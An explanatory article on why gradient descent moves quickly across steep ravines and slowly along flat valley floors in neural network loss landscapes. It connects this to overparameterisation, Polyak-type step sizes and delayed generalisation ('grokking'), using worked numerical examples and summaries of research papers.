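# Why gradient descent stalls in ravines: fast descent, slow movement along the valley floor, and delayed generalisation

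## The fast fall in training loss and the long wait after it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function gives the right outputs for a collection of examples. The error on these examples often drops steeply at first and then barely falls for a long time, although the weights keep changing. In some networks, performance on new examples improves only during this second stage, in extreme cases after a thousand times as many weight updates as it took to fit the training examples.

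A walk downhill is a fairly good picture of the two stages, with the weights as the position and the error as the height of the ground. In many networks the ground is shaped like a ravine, with steep walls and a long floor that is level or almost level. Training reaches the floor quickly and then moves slowly along it. It is less clear whether this slow movement also explains the late improvement on new examples.

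### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A model with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show most of the ideas. It multiplies its input by u and then by v. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. The model's output for this example is uv, and a common measure of its error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs, ½(uv − 1)². With u = 2 and v = 1, the output is 2 and the error is ½. Reducing v to ½ makes the output 1 and the error zero.

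The training loss is the average of such errors over all the training examples. The test loss is the same average over examples not used in training. The two can differ greatly. A network that has merely stored the answers to 4,000 sums can have a training loss near zero and a high test loss, because its answers to any other sum are only guesses. A network generalises when it also does well on examples it was not trained on.

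Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering the training loss. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each step moves every weight against its slope by the size of the slope times a fixed learning rate η. At u = 2 and v = 1 the slopes are 1 and 2. With η = 0.1, one step takes the weights to 1.9 and 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. A second step lowers it to about 0.05. If the learning rate is too large, a step can increase the loss. With η = 1, the first step takes the weights to u = 1 and v = −1, which changes the output to −1 and raises the loss to 2.

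Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it at each step from a new, small random batch of examples. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes training ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, for 450,000 steps on batches of 256 images from a set of 1.28 million. That amounts to 90 passes through the set, whereas 450,000 exact steps would need 450,000 passes. Each estimate has a random error, called gradient noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. At a constant learning rate, this noise keeps the weights fluctuating even when they are close to a minimum.

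Curvature (h) measures how fast the slope changes from place to place. If the loss for a single weight a is 5a², its slope is 10a, so moving a by 1 changes the slope by 10, and the curvature is 10. If the loss is 0.005a², the curvature is 0.01. With many weights, the loss has a curvature in every direction. A matrix called the Hessian holds all these curvatures, and the largest at a given point is called the sharpness.

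A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. The model with u and v is overparameterised because it has two weights and one training example. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all give a loss of zero, as does every other point on the curve uv = 1. This curve is the model's zero-loss set, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data exactly. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) plotted almost the same surface, (1 − w₁w₂)², as a simple guide to larger networks, and predicted that the best settings in those networks would also form a connected set.

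### What a ravine is

The loss 5a² + 0.005b², where a and b are weights, has a curvature of 10 in the direction of a and 0.01 in the direction of b. Its surface is a trough with steep sides and a floor that slopes very gently towards the minimum, where both weights are zero. If gradient descent starts at a = 1 and b = 1 with a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves a but reduces b by only 0.05%. After ten steps, a is below 0.001 and b is still 0.995. The loss has fallen by about 99.9%, but b has moved only 0.5% of the way to zero.

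This is a ravine, with high curvature across it and little or none along it. The low points along it form the valley floor, which may slope gently, as here, or be exactly level, like the curve uv = 1.

The word "ravine" entered the study of optimisation through the "ravine method" in Gel'fand and Tsetlin's *The principle of nonlocal search in automatic optimization systems* (1961). Attouch, Fadili and Kungurtsev (2024), in *The stochastic Ravine accelerated gradient method with general extrapolation coefficients*, trace the name to water in the mountains, which runs quickly down small steep ravines and then follows the main river along the valley. In that image the ravines are the steep part, but later usage applies the name to the whole formation, including the slow river.

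*Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* (Sutton, 1986) applied the word "ravine" to neural networks, and defined ravines as "places which curve more sharply in some directions than others". Sutton objected that gradient descent takes its longest steps across the ravine, where the surface is steep, and its shortest steps where long ones would help. He also gave a reason to expect ravines in networks. Suppose an output unit receives signals from three other units through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, changing the weights that feed the third unit affects the output ten times as much as the same change at the second, and a hundred times as much as at the first. Ordinary differences in the size of weights are therefore enough to make the surface much steeper in some directions than in others.

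### A thousand steps to fit, a million to generalise

The best-known case of a long wait comes from a group mostly at OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they found it by accident when they left a small network training far beyond the usual stopping point. They named the effect "grokking", a word from science fiction. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Their main example was division modulo 97, where numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 97 count as equal. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 5. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it couldn't tell from the input that the symbols were numbers or that 34 is close to 35.

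The researchers trained the network on a random half of the full table's 9,312 entries. It was a small transformer, the design that also underlies language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Most of their other runs included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, but they switched it off for this one.

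Training accuracy, the share of training equations that the network answers correctly, was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level. If the run used the paper's usual batch of 512 equations, the network had seen each training equation about 110 times by the time it fitted them, and about 110,000 times by the time it generalised. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

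The length of the wait depended strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this on a different table, which lists the result of applying one reordering of five objects after another. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data, however, stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the data shrank. With plentiful data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, so the long delays occur when the training set is only just large enough for the network to generalise.

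The million-step figure is deliberately extreme: Power and colleagues left out weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines such delays as the time to generalise divided by the time to fit. In their run, the ratio was about 1,000. Later in 2022, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, showed a transformer that had fitted modular addition by step 1,000 and generalised by step 20,000, a ratio of at most 20 between those two snapshots.

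*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) shortened the wait much further by forcing the vectors inside small transformers to keep a length of one while the networks learned addition modulo 113. Among the settings with weight decay, the unconstrained runs that generalised took 8 to 37 times as long on average as the constrained ones. In the most favourable comparison, the average fell from 24,680 steps to 660. When the constrained networks had neither weight decay nor a further constraint on the output weights, none generalised within 50,000 steps.

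The delay does not always occur. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and separately measured how long a network takes to generalise and how long it takes to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, because they generalised faster than they memorised. Larger networks memorise faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. The delay also depends on the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found a delay in all 20 of its runs on modular multiplication and in none of its 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones.

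Delayed generalisation thus has two parts, a quick fit and a slow process after it, and a theory of movement along a valley floor can apply only to the slow part. The effect is not strictly confined to arithmetic. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lag in language models trained on ordinary text. For five points of grammar, the models handled sentences whose key phrase had occurred in the training text before they handled comparable sentences whose key phrase had not.

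### What could be moving the weights

Movement along a floor can change the test loss even when the training loss stays at zero. Suppose that a model predicts px + qy, that the true rule is x + y, and that the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, with the answer 2. Every pair of weights with p + q = 2 fits this example exactly, so the floor is a straight, level line. On a test example with x = 1 and y = 0, the weights p = 3 and q = −1 predict 3 where the answer is 1, a loss of 2, while p = 1 and q = 1 are exactly right. Moving along the floor from the first pair to the second would look like grokking, because the test loss would fall a lot while the training loss stayed the same. Such movement doesn't always help. In the model with u and v, every point on the curve uv = 1 gives the same prediction for every input, so moving along its floor doesn't change the test loss.

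For a real network, the questions are what moves the weights while the training loss hardly changes, how fast they move, and whether that movement explains the delay in generalisation. The last question is still open. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) examines what determines the time between fitting and generalising, and notes that similar learning curves can have different causes.

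There are four main candidates for the cause of the movement:

- A slight slope in the floor makes the weights drift steadily downhill, over a distance proportional to the number of steps.
- Gradient noise jostles the weights into diffusion, a random walk whose typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and on which Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, bases an explanation of the delay.
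- Oscillation between the walls, which occurs when the learning rate is large for the curvature, can push the weights along the floor towards places where the ravine is less sharp.
- Weight decay pulls the weights along the floor towards solutions in which they are smaller.

The million-step run did not use weight decay, so weight decay cannot have caused any movement there. But Power and colleagues found it the most effective of the changes they tried. In their tests on the table of reorderings, it more than halved the training data that the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

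## Why gradient descent is quick across a ravine and slow along it

### One direction at a time

The loss ½hx² has a single weight x, a constant curvature h and its minimum at x = 0. Its slope is hx, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes x to x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x. Every step therefore multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. In the loss 5a² + 0.005b², the curvature along a is 10, so a learning rate of 0.05 multiplied a by 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 at every step.

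A quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate problems of this kind, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the loss is a sum of terms ½hx², one for each direction. Goh (2017) uses this in *Why Momentum Really Works* to show that after t steps, the error in a direction of curvature h is (1 − ηh)^t times its initial value, regardless of the other directions. Most smooth losses are close to quadratic near a minimum, so the rule also describes gradient descent there, unless the curvature in some direction is zero.

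The error shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/h. This has to hold in every direction, so the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. When η is between 1/h and 2/h, the factor is negative, and the weight jumps from one wall of the ravine to the other, landing lower each time. Above 2/h, it lands higher each time. With a curvature of 100, the limit is 0.02. A learning rate of 0.019 multiplies the error by −0.9 each step, and a learning rate of 0.03 multiplies it by −2. This limit is for a quadratic loss, and MacDonald and Vidal (2026) note in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* that deep network training frequently exceeds it.

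Suppose a ravine has a curvature of 100 across it and 0.01 along it, and η = 0.01. Each step multiplies the error across the ravine by 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, so a single step removes it. Each step multiplies the error along the floor by 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999, so cutting that error to a hundredth takes about 46,000 steps. If both errors are 1 at the start, the first step lowers the loss from 50.005 to about 0.005, and the loss curve already looks as if it has converged.

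The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 10,000 here. When η is 1 divided by the largest curvature, gradient descent needs at most on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the minimum loss, according to the standard analysis in *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025). The 46,000 steps in the example are about κ times the natural logarithm of 100.

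A better learning rate helps only modestly. Goh shows that the slowest-shrinking error shrinks fastest when the rate is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures, which is just under 0.02 in the example. This rate cuts the 46,000 steps to about 23,000, but it also makes the factor across the ravine −0.9998, so the weights bounce between the walls for as long as they move slowly along the floor. After 1,000 steps the loss is still about 34, whereas the smaller learning rate brought it to 0.005 in one step. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, does better because it can replace κ by roughly its square root in the step count.

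Ravines of this kind arise in ordinary problems. One of Goh's examples is a grid of pixels where the objective pulls a few pixels towards 1 and every pixel towards its neighbours. The solution is a grid of ones. Each gradient step mostly averages neighbouring pixels, which removes small local differences quickly. The value 1 spreads slowly outwards from the few chosen pixels, because broad, smooth patterns of error are the directions of low curvature.

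When Goh fits a curve to data points, the slow directions, which have the smallest curvature, are also the most sensitive to errors in the data. Stopping gradient descent before it has travelled along them can therefore give better predictions on new data, which is the opposite of what happens in grokking.

### A floor that flattens towards the minimum

In the quadratic case, each step removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the second hundredfold reduction takes as many steps as the first. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence because the error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Convergence is sublinear when each further hundredfold reduction takes more steps than the one before, which happens when the valley floor flattens out.

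The simplest such floor is x⁴/4. Its slope is x³ and its curvature is 3x², which falls to zero at the minimum. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηx², which approaches 1 as x shrinks. This increases 1/x² by about 2η per step, so after t steps x is about 1/√(2ηt). With η = 0.01, reaching x = 0.01 takes about 500,000 steps. The loss falls as 1/t².

On a cubic floor, x³/3 for positive x, the update is x(1 − ηx). Here 1/x grows by about η per step, x falls as 1/(ηt), and the loss falls as 1/t³. The steps needed from x = 1, again with η = 0.01, are roughly:

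| Loss along the floor | to x = 0.1 | to x = 0.01 | to x = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005x² (curvature 0.01) | 23,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| x³/3 | 900 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| x⁴/4 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |

The quartic floor is quicker than the quadratic one at first, because it is steeper far from the minimum, but then falls far behind.

A larger learning rate would help on the flat part, and if the floor were the only problem, one could raise η as x shrinks. The Polyak step, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1969, does this. It sets the learning rate to the current loss minus the minimum loss, divided by the squared length of the gradient. On x⁴/4 this is 1/(4x²), and the update becomes ¾x. Sixteen steps then reduce x as much as 500,000 steps do at a fixed learning rate.

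The rule requires knowing the minimum value of the loss, and *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) points out that its general guarantee for smooth convex (bowl-shaped) losses is no better than that of a constant learning rate. The ravine's walls are a more serious obstacle. At x = 0.01 the Polyak learning rate is 2,500, and if the walls have curvature 100, a step at that rate multiplies any small error across the ravine by about −250,000.

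### A curved floor

Real valley floors also bend. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with x⁴ + 10(y − x²)², a variant of Rosenbrock's function, which is a standard test problem for optimisers. The second term is zero on the parabola y = x² and rises steeply on both sides of it. On the parabola only x⁴ is left, so the floor slopes gently to a minimum at the origin.

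Near the origin, the curvature across the ravine is 20, so the stability limit for the learning rate is 0.1. At the learning rate Davis and colleagues used, 0.0125, each step removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the parabola. Movement along the parabola follows the quartic pattern, so 1/x² grows by about 0.1 per step, and reaching x = 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps.

Polyak steps alone do not solve this. Suppose short steps have brought the weights to x = 0.1, very close to the parabola. A Polyak step there has a learning rate of about 6.5, more than 500 times the short one. It reduces x to 0.075 and the loss from 0.0001 to about 0.000035. But the step is straight and the floor is curved, so the weights end up about 0.0006 to one side of the parabola. From there the gradient points mainly across the ravine, and the next Polyak step has a learning rate of only 0.21, which changes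 x by about 1%. Because 0.21 is still above the stability limit, the step also moves the weights to the other side of the floor, further out than before, and more than doubles the loss.

The remedy is to return to the valley floor before taking another long step. Davis and colleagues' method, GDPolyak, takes a fixed number of short steps at a constant learning rate, then one Polyak step, and repeats. On the Rosenbrock-type function, they ran 50 rounds, each with 100 short steps. By the formula above, 5,000 short steps alone would bring x only to about 0.045. Fifty long steps that each remove a quarter of x would shrink it almost two-million-fold. In their plots, constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone both converged sublinearly, while GDPolyak converged linearly and its long steps grew exponentially from round to round.

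### Splitting the loss into walls and floor

To prove that this works in general, Davis and colleagues needed a precise definition of the floor. They use the word "ravine" for the floor itself, and define it as a manifold, a smooth curve or surface of any dimension, with two properties. At the minimum, the manifold must point exactly in the directions in which the Hessian has zero curvature. There must also be a smooth map R that sends each nearby point w to a point R(w) on the manifold, such that

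loss(w) − loss(R(w)) ≥ C‖w − R(w)‖²

for some positive constant C. In words, the loss must rise at least quadratically as one leaves the floor. The map has to leave points on the manifold where they are and, at the minimum, must behave to first order like a perpendicular projection.

For the Rosenbrock-type function, R moves a point vertically to the parabola, from (x, y) to (x, x²). The loss falls by exactly 10(y − x²)², so C is 10. Moving each point to the nearest point on the parabola would not work, because the loss there can be higher than at the starting point. This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a ravine. For example, a quadratic loss with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 has no zero curvature, so by this definition its floor is just the minimum.

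Any sufficiently smooth loss has such a floor at a minimum. One way to construct it is to fix the weights in the flat directions, find the lowest point in the steep directions, and repeat for every nearby setting of the fixed weights. On the Rosenbrock-type function this means finding the y with the lowest loss for each x, which gives the parabola. The floor is not unique. Davis and colleagues give a loss on the plane with two floors, one of them a circle, that meet only at the minimum. This doesn't affect GDPolyak, which never has to locate the floor.

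The loss then splits into two parts. The part along the floor is the loss at the nearest floor point, and the part across is whatever remains. Davis and colleagues assume that the part along the floor grows as a fixed power p of the distance to the minimum, and prove three things about the steps:

- Short steps shrink the distance to the floor by a constant factor each time, until it is small compared with the remaining distance along the floor raised to the power p − 1. On a quartic floor this is the cube.
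- The short steps undo little of the progress already made along the floor.
- A Polyak step from that close shrinks the remaining distance along the floor by a constant factor, although it can leave the weights off the floor by up to three times that distance.

Together these give the theorem that if a smooth loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the distance from its minimum, and training starts close enough to that minimum, GDPolyak comes within ε of it after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to log²(1/ε). The logarithm is squared because the number of rounds and the number of short steps in each round both grow as log(1/ε). More short steps are needed in later rounds because the weights must be ever closer to the floor for a long step to work. Lowering the target loss from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore takes about four times as many steps, compared with a hundred times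 as many for a constant learning rate on a quartic floor.

Along the valley floor, the loss has no quadratic term because the curvature there is zero. It has no cubic term either, because a cubic is negative on one side and would take the loss below its minimum. The first term that can appear is the fourth-order one, so a fourth-order lower bound is enough to fix p at 4. When there are many minima, the theorem also requires them all to have the same number of flat directions. The loss x²y² breaks this condition. Its minima are the points on the two axes, and each has one flat direction except the origin, which has two.

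Like the Polyak step, GDPolyak requires the minimum loss, which is often zero by construction for an overparameterised model. If only a lower bound is known, a second version of the method improves the estimate as it runs, but this adds another logarithmic factor to the complexity bound. The theorem applies only near the end of training, when the weights are close to a minimum, and it assumes exact gradients, without the noise of SGD.

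### Why spare weights flatten the floor

Quartic floors also occur outside test functions, because extra weights readily produce them. Davis and colleagues studied matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Low rank means that a few vectors are enough to build the matrix. The usual approach is to write the matrix as BBᵀ, where B is a tall matrix with k columns, and train B by gradient descent. The true rank r is rarely known, so people err on the side of a large k.

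A 2 × 2 example shows the consequence. Let the target have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 1. With the right number of columns, one, B consists of two weights p and q, and the loss is the sum of squared errors over the four entries:

(p² − 1)² + 2p²q² + q⁴.

At the solution, p is 1 and q is 0. For a small error in q, the middle term makes the loss grow as 2q², so the curvature in q is positive and convergence is linear. If we add a spare column, p sits in the first column and q in the second. The two no longer interact, so the middle term vanishes and an error in q adds only q⁴ to the loss, because the spare column contributes q² and the loss squares it.

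Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved the corresponding slowdown from small random starting weights. The loss falls exponentially in the number of steps T with the exact rank, but with spare columns it cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/T², the same rate as on the floor x⁴/4. Davis and colleagues tested a 100 × 100 target of rank 2, giving B four columns. Gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.05 slowed down as predicted, and so did pure Polyak steps. GDPolyak, with 50 rounds of 300 short steps, converged nearly linearly.

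Extra weights do not always have this effect. The symmetric form BBᵀ multiplies a number by itself. If the model instead uses two separate factors, the loss for a target of zero is (xy)², and gradient descent with small steps keeps x² − y² almost constant. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.5, it ends near x = 0.87 and y = 0, where the curvature in the y direction is about 1.5 and convergence is linear. It reaches the flat point at the origin only if x and y start equal in size. *Computing Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz exponents via composition and symmetry* (2026) proves more generally that, for two matrix factors with more columns than needed, a small enough constant learning rate gives linear convergence from almost every starting point of a certain form. Linear convergence can still be slow, because if x and y both start small, x² − y² is small too, and so is the curvature where they end up. Davis and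 colleagues make the same point about two-factor matrix sensing, where the linear rate can be extremely slow after a small start.

A similar slowdown occurs in a very small neural network. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) trained a "student" network to imitate one "teacher" neuron on random inputs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The student's output is the sum of n such neurons. With n = 1, the loss falls exponentially. With two or more neurons, the loss after T steps is proportional to 1/T³, and Xu and Du proved that this rate is exact, with high probability, for small random starting weights. Reaching a loss of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps as reaching 10⁻⁶, whereas with exponential decay it would take only twice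 as many.

The reason is that two neurons can compensate for each other's tilt. Suppose both point in the teacher's direction and their lengths add up to the teacher's length, so that the student is exactly right. If one then tilts slightly to the left and the other equally to the right, with their sum fixed, the output stays right for inputs that activate both neurons or neither. It is wrong only for the thin wedge of inputs that activate one neuron and not the other. If the tilt is z, the share of inputs in the wedge is proportional to z and the squared error on them to z², so the loss is of order z³. When a single neuron tilts, no other neuron compensates, so its output is wrong for about half of all inputs and its loss grows as z².

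Xu and Du's proof also reproduces the two stages of training. The student neurons first turn towards the teacher while they are still short. They then grow until their combined length matches the teacher's, and the mismatch in length shrinks exponentially. The remaining sideways differences between the student neurons shrink only in proportion to 1/T. For two student neurons, Davis and colleagues proved that the floor is the set of weights whose sum equals the teacher's, with p = 3, so their theorem covers this case. In their experiment with 100 inputs, GDPolyak again converged nearly linearly, while the two methods it was compared with slowed down. This slow stage is not a model of grokking. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so training loss and test loss are identical and neither can lag behind the other.

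### Knowing when to take a long step

With GDPolyak, users must choose the number of short steps in advance. *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) replaces this fixed schedule with a test at every step, based on the ratio of the loss to the 4/3 power of the gradient's length. On a floor of the form u⁴, the gradient is 4u³, so the ratio is about 0.157 however small u is. On a wall, the ratio tends to zero near the bottom because a quadratic loss shrinks faster than the 4/3 power of its gradient. A ratio above a chosen threshold therefore indicates that the weights are on the floor and a long step is safe.

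Davis and Drusvyatskiy tried this on two small functions, with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.12, just below the value on the floor. The method came within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum in 66 steps on one function and 80 on the other. A tuned GDPolyak needed 84 on both, and its best schedule was a single short step for each long one. By the quartic formula, constant steps with the same learning rate of 1 would need about 125 billion. The proof is much shorter than the original and does not treat the floor as a manifold, but it assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and is convex near it. Convexity prevents the floor from bending as sharply as a parabola does. The function that took 80 steps has a parabolic floor and is not convex, so the proof does not cover it, although the method still worked.

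Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, applied the idea to a common statistical task, describing data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. Suppose the data form one cluster centred at zero and the model fits two clusters of equal weight. Moving both centres in the same direction shifts the model's average, and the loss grows quadratically. Moving them apart by equal amounts keeps the average fixed and only widens the blend slightly, so the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance moved. Gradient descent is again slow in a direction where surplus parts of the model move apart but their combined effect hardly changes.

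Gradient methods can get stuck at bad solutions when the model has exactly the right number of clusters. Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues shows that extra clusters avoid this when the true ones are well separated. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted 20 clusters to five-dimensional data from three true clusters. Ordinary gradient steps stalled because the centres assigned to the same true cluster were slow to come together. Taking one Polyak step after every 20 ordinary ones removed most of that spread. If the combined weight of the fitted clusters around a true one is off by a relative amount Δ, the loss levels off at a height proportional to Δ², and larger mismatches can also disrupt the acceleration.

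Those experiments used a fixed batch of ten million samples, and the proofs assume unlimited data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the slowdown is not inherent in having too many parameters. The evidence supports them for these losses, since a constant learning rate takes billions of steps to travel along the same floor that a well-timed mixture of short and long steps covers in fewer than a hundred. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown the same for a large network trained on noisy gradients. The method also needs the floor to slope at least slightly. On an exactly level floor such as uv = 1, the gradient is zero at every point, so gradient descent with small steps stops where it first lands.

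## Why overparameterised networks have flat valley floors

### Counting weights against examples

A model with more weights than training examples normally has exactly level valley floors, such as the curve uv = 1. Fitting one example exactly means the model's output for that input must equal a particular number, which gives one equation in the weights. One equation in two unknowns usually leaves a curve of solutions, and one equation in three unknowns leaves a surface. Each further example removes another dimension, so n examples and D weights leave a zero-loss set of dimension D − n. If D is smaller than n, there is normally no exact fit.

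When a model has several outputs, fitting each example exactly imposes one equation per output. A network that passes 28 × 28-pixel images of digits through two layers of 200 units to ten outputs has 199,210 weights. Fitting 5,000 images therefore imposes 50,000 equations, which leaves a floor with 149,210 dimensions.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that, for networks built from smooth functions, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the training data. The theorem does not rule out an empty set. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the count to networks with several outputs and reports that the set is not empty when the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. Most real networks are narrower than that, and for them an exact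 fit was only expected to exist.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, state the condition on the weights. Each training example's output has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the output fastest. At every point of the zero-loss set, these n gradients must be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A small movement in any direction at right angles to all n gradients leaves every training output unchanged to first order, and independence ensures that there are exactly D − n such directions.

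With squared error, the Hessian at a zero-loss point depends only on the same gradients, so the curvature is positive in the n directions they span, which form the valley walls, and zero in the other D − n directions.

The condition can fail when two examples are identical, because their gradients are then identical too. If their targets also match, the second example adds no constraint and the floor gains a dimension. If their targets differ, no exact fit exists. The condition can also fail at particular points. If the model uv has the target 0 instead of 1, the zero-loss set consists of the two axes, and the condition fails where they cross, at the origin, because the gradient of the output, (v, u), is zero there. Changing the target to 0.001 replaces the cross with a smooth curve, which is why the theorem allows a small change to the data. The quartic floors in matrix sensing arise in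 the same way, because the spare columns are zero at the solution and so the output does not depend on them to first order.

Proofs about movement along the valley floor usually exclude degenerate points by assumption. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) assume that every non-zero curvature on the floor stays above some positive constant, and note that in many models this holds only once some degenerate points are excluded.

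### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

Symmetry is a second source of flatness, and it does not depend on the number of examples. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into a unit therefore doubles its output, and halving all the weights out of it cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. The same is true for any positive factor and its reciprocal, so each hidden ReLU unit adds a direction in which the loss is exactly constant. Linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another, have even more such directions, because multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse also leaves the function unchanged.

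These directions exist on both the walls and the floor, and moving along them cannot change the test loss. Other directions along the floor are flat because there are more parameters than equations to satisfy. Moving along those keeps the output fixed only at the training inputs, so it can change predictions elsewhere, as it did in the model px + qy.

### The floor uv = 1

The model with weights u and v and loss ½(uv − 1)² has a level floor of dimension 2 − 1 = 1, the curve uv = 1. The rescaling symmetry accounts for all of it, since doubling u and halving v moves the weights along the curve. On the floor, the Hessian has the rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its eigenvalues are u² + v², which is the curvature across the floor, and 0, the curvature along it. The floor is flattest at u = v = 1 and its walls steepen in both directions from there:

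| Point on the floor | Curvature across | Largest stable learning rate | u² − v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 2, v = ½ | 4.25 | 0.47 | 3.75 |
| u = 4, v = ¼ | 16.06 | 0.12 | 15.94 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.02 | 99.99 |

The quantity in the last column determines where training ends. The slopes of the loss are (uv − 1)v for u and (uv − 1)u for v. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, u² and v² therefore both change at the rate −2uv(uv − 1), so their difference stays constant. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, derive this for the same loss. The paths are hyperbolas that cross the valley floor, uv = 1, at right angles. Each path meets a given branch of the floor at a single point, which the starting weights determine.

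With steps of ordinary size, u² − v² is only approximately conserved, because each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². Suppose training starts at u = 4 and v = 0.35 with η = 0.01. The curvature across the floor is about 16, so each step removes about 16% of the error. After 30 steps the loss has fallen from 0.08 to about two millionths. The weights come to rest near u = 3.99 and v = 0.25, and u² − v² has changed by less than 0.01%. Gradient descent never reaches the balanced point (1, 1). Label noise or weight decay would break the conservation and move the weights towards it.

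### How spare units join separate minima

The curve uv = 1 has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them must cross an axis, where one weight is zero and the loss is ½. A zero-loss set can therefore consist of several disconnected pieces.

A second unit removes the barrier. Suppose the model is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, with u₁ = 4, v₁ = ¼ and the other two weights at zero. Raising u₂ to 1 changes nothing, because v₂ is zero. Next, v₂ rises to 1 while v₁ falls to zero, keeping the sum of the two products at 1. Now u₁ has no effect and can move from 4 to −4. Finally, v₂ returns to zero while v₁ moves to −¼, again keeping the sum at 1. The first unit's weights are now on the other branch of the one-unit model, and the loss has been zero throughout.

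The same holds for networks that imitate a fixed set of target ReLU neurons on random inputs. Their minima must fit infinitely many examples, so having more parameters than examples cannot explain any flatness. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) shows that if the network and the target both have n neurons, there are n! isolated minima, one for each way of matching the network's neurons to the target's. With one more neuron, there is a continuous set of minima, because two neurons can reproduce one target neuron by splitting its weights in any proportion.

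*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one extra neuron to each layer connects such separate minima into a single zero-loss set. For a network with one hidden layer, this set consists of flat pieces, each with at least as many dimensions as there are spare neurons. Families of saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss can still decrease, far outnumber these pieces when there are few spare neurons, but the pieces far outnumber the families when there are many.

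Earlier experiments on real networks, run by several groups between 2016 and 2018, found that simple low-loss paths connect the solutions of separately trained networks, a property known as mode connectivity. Li and colleagues cite this work along with a 2019 explanation by Kuditipudi and colleagues. In one of the experiments, Garipov and colleagues (2018) trained two networks from different random starts, held both fixed, and then trained the bend of a curve between them until the loss was low along its whole length.

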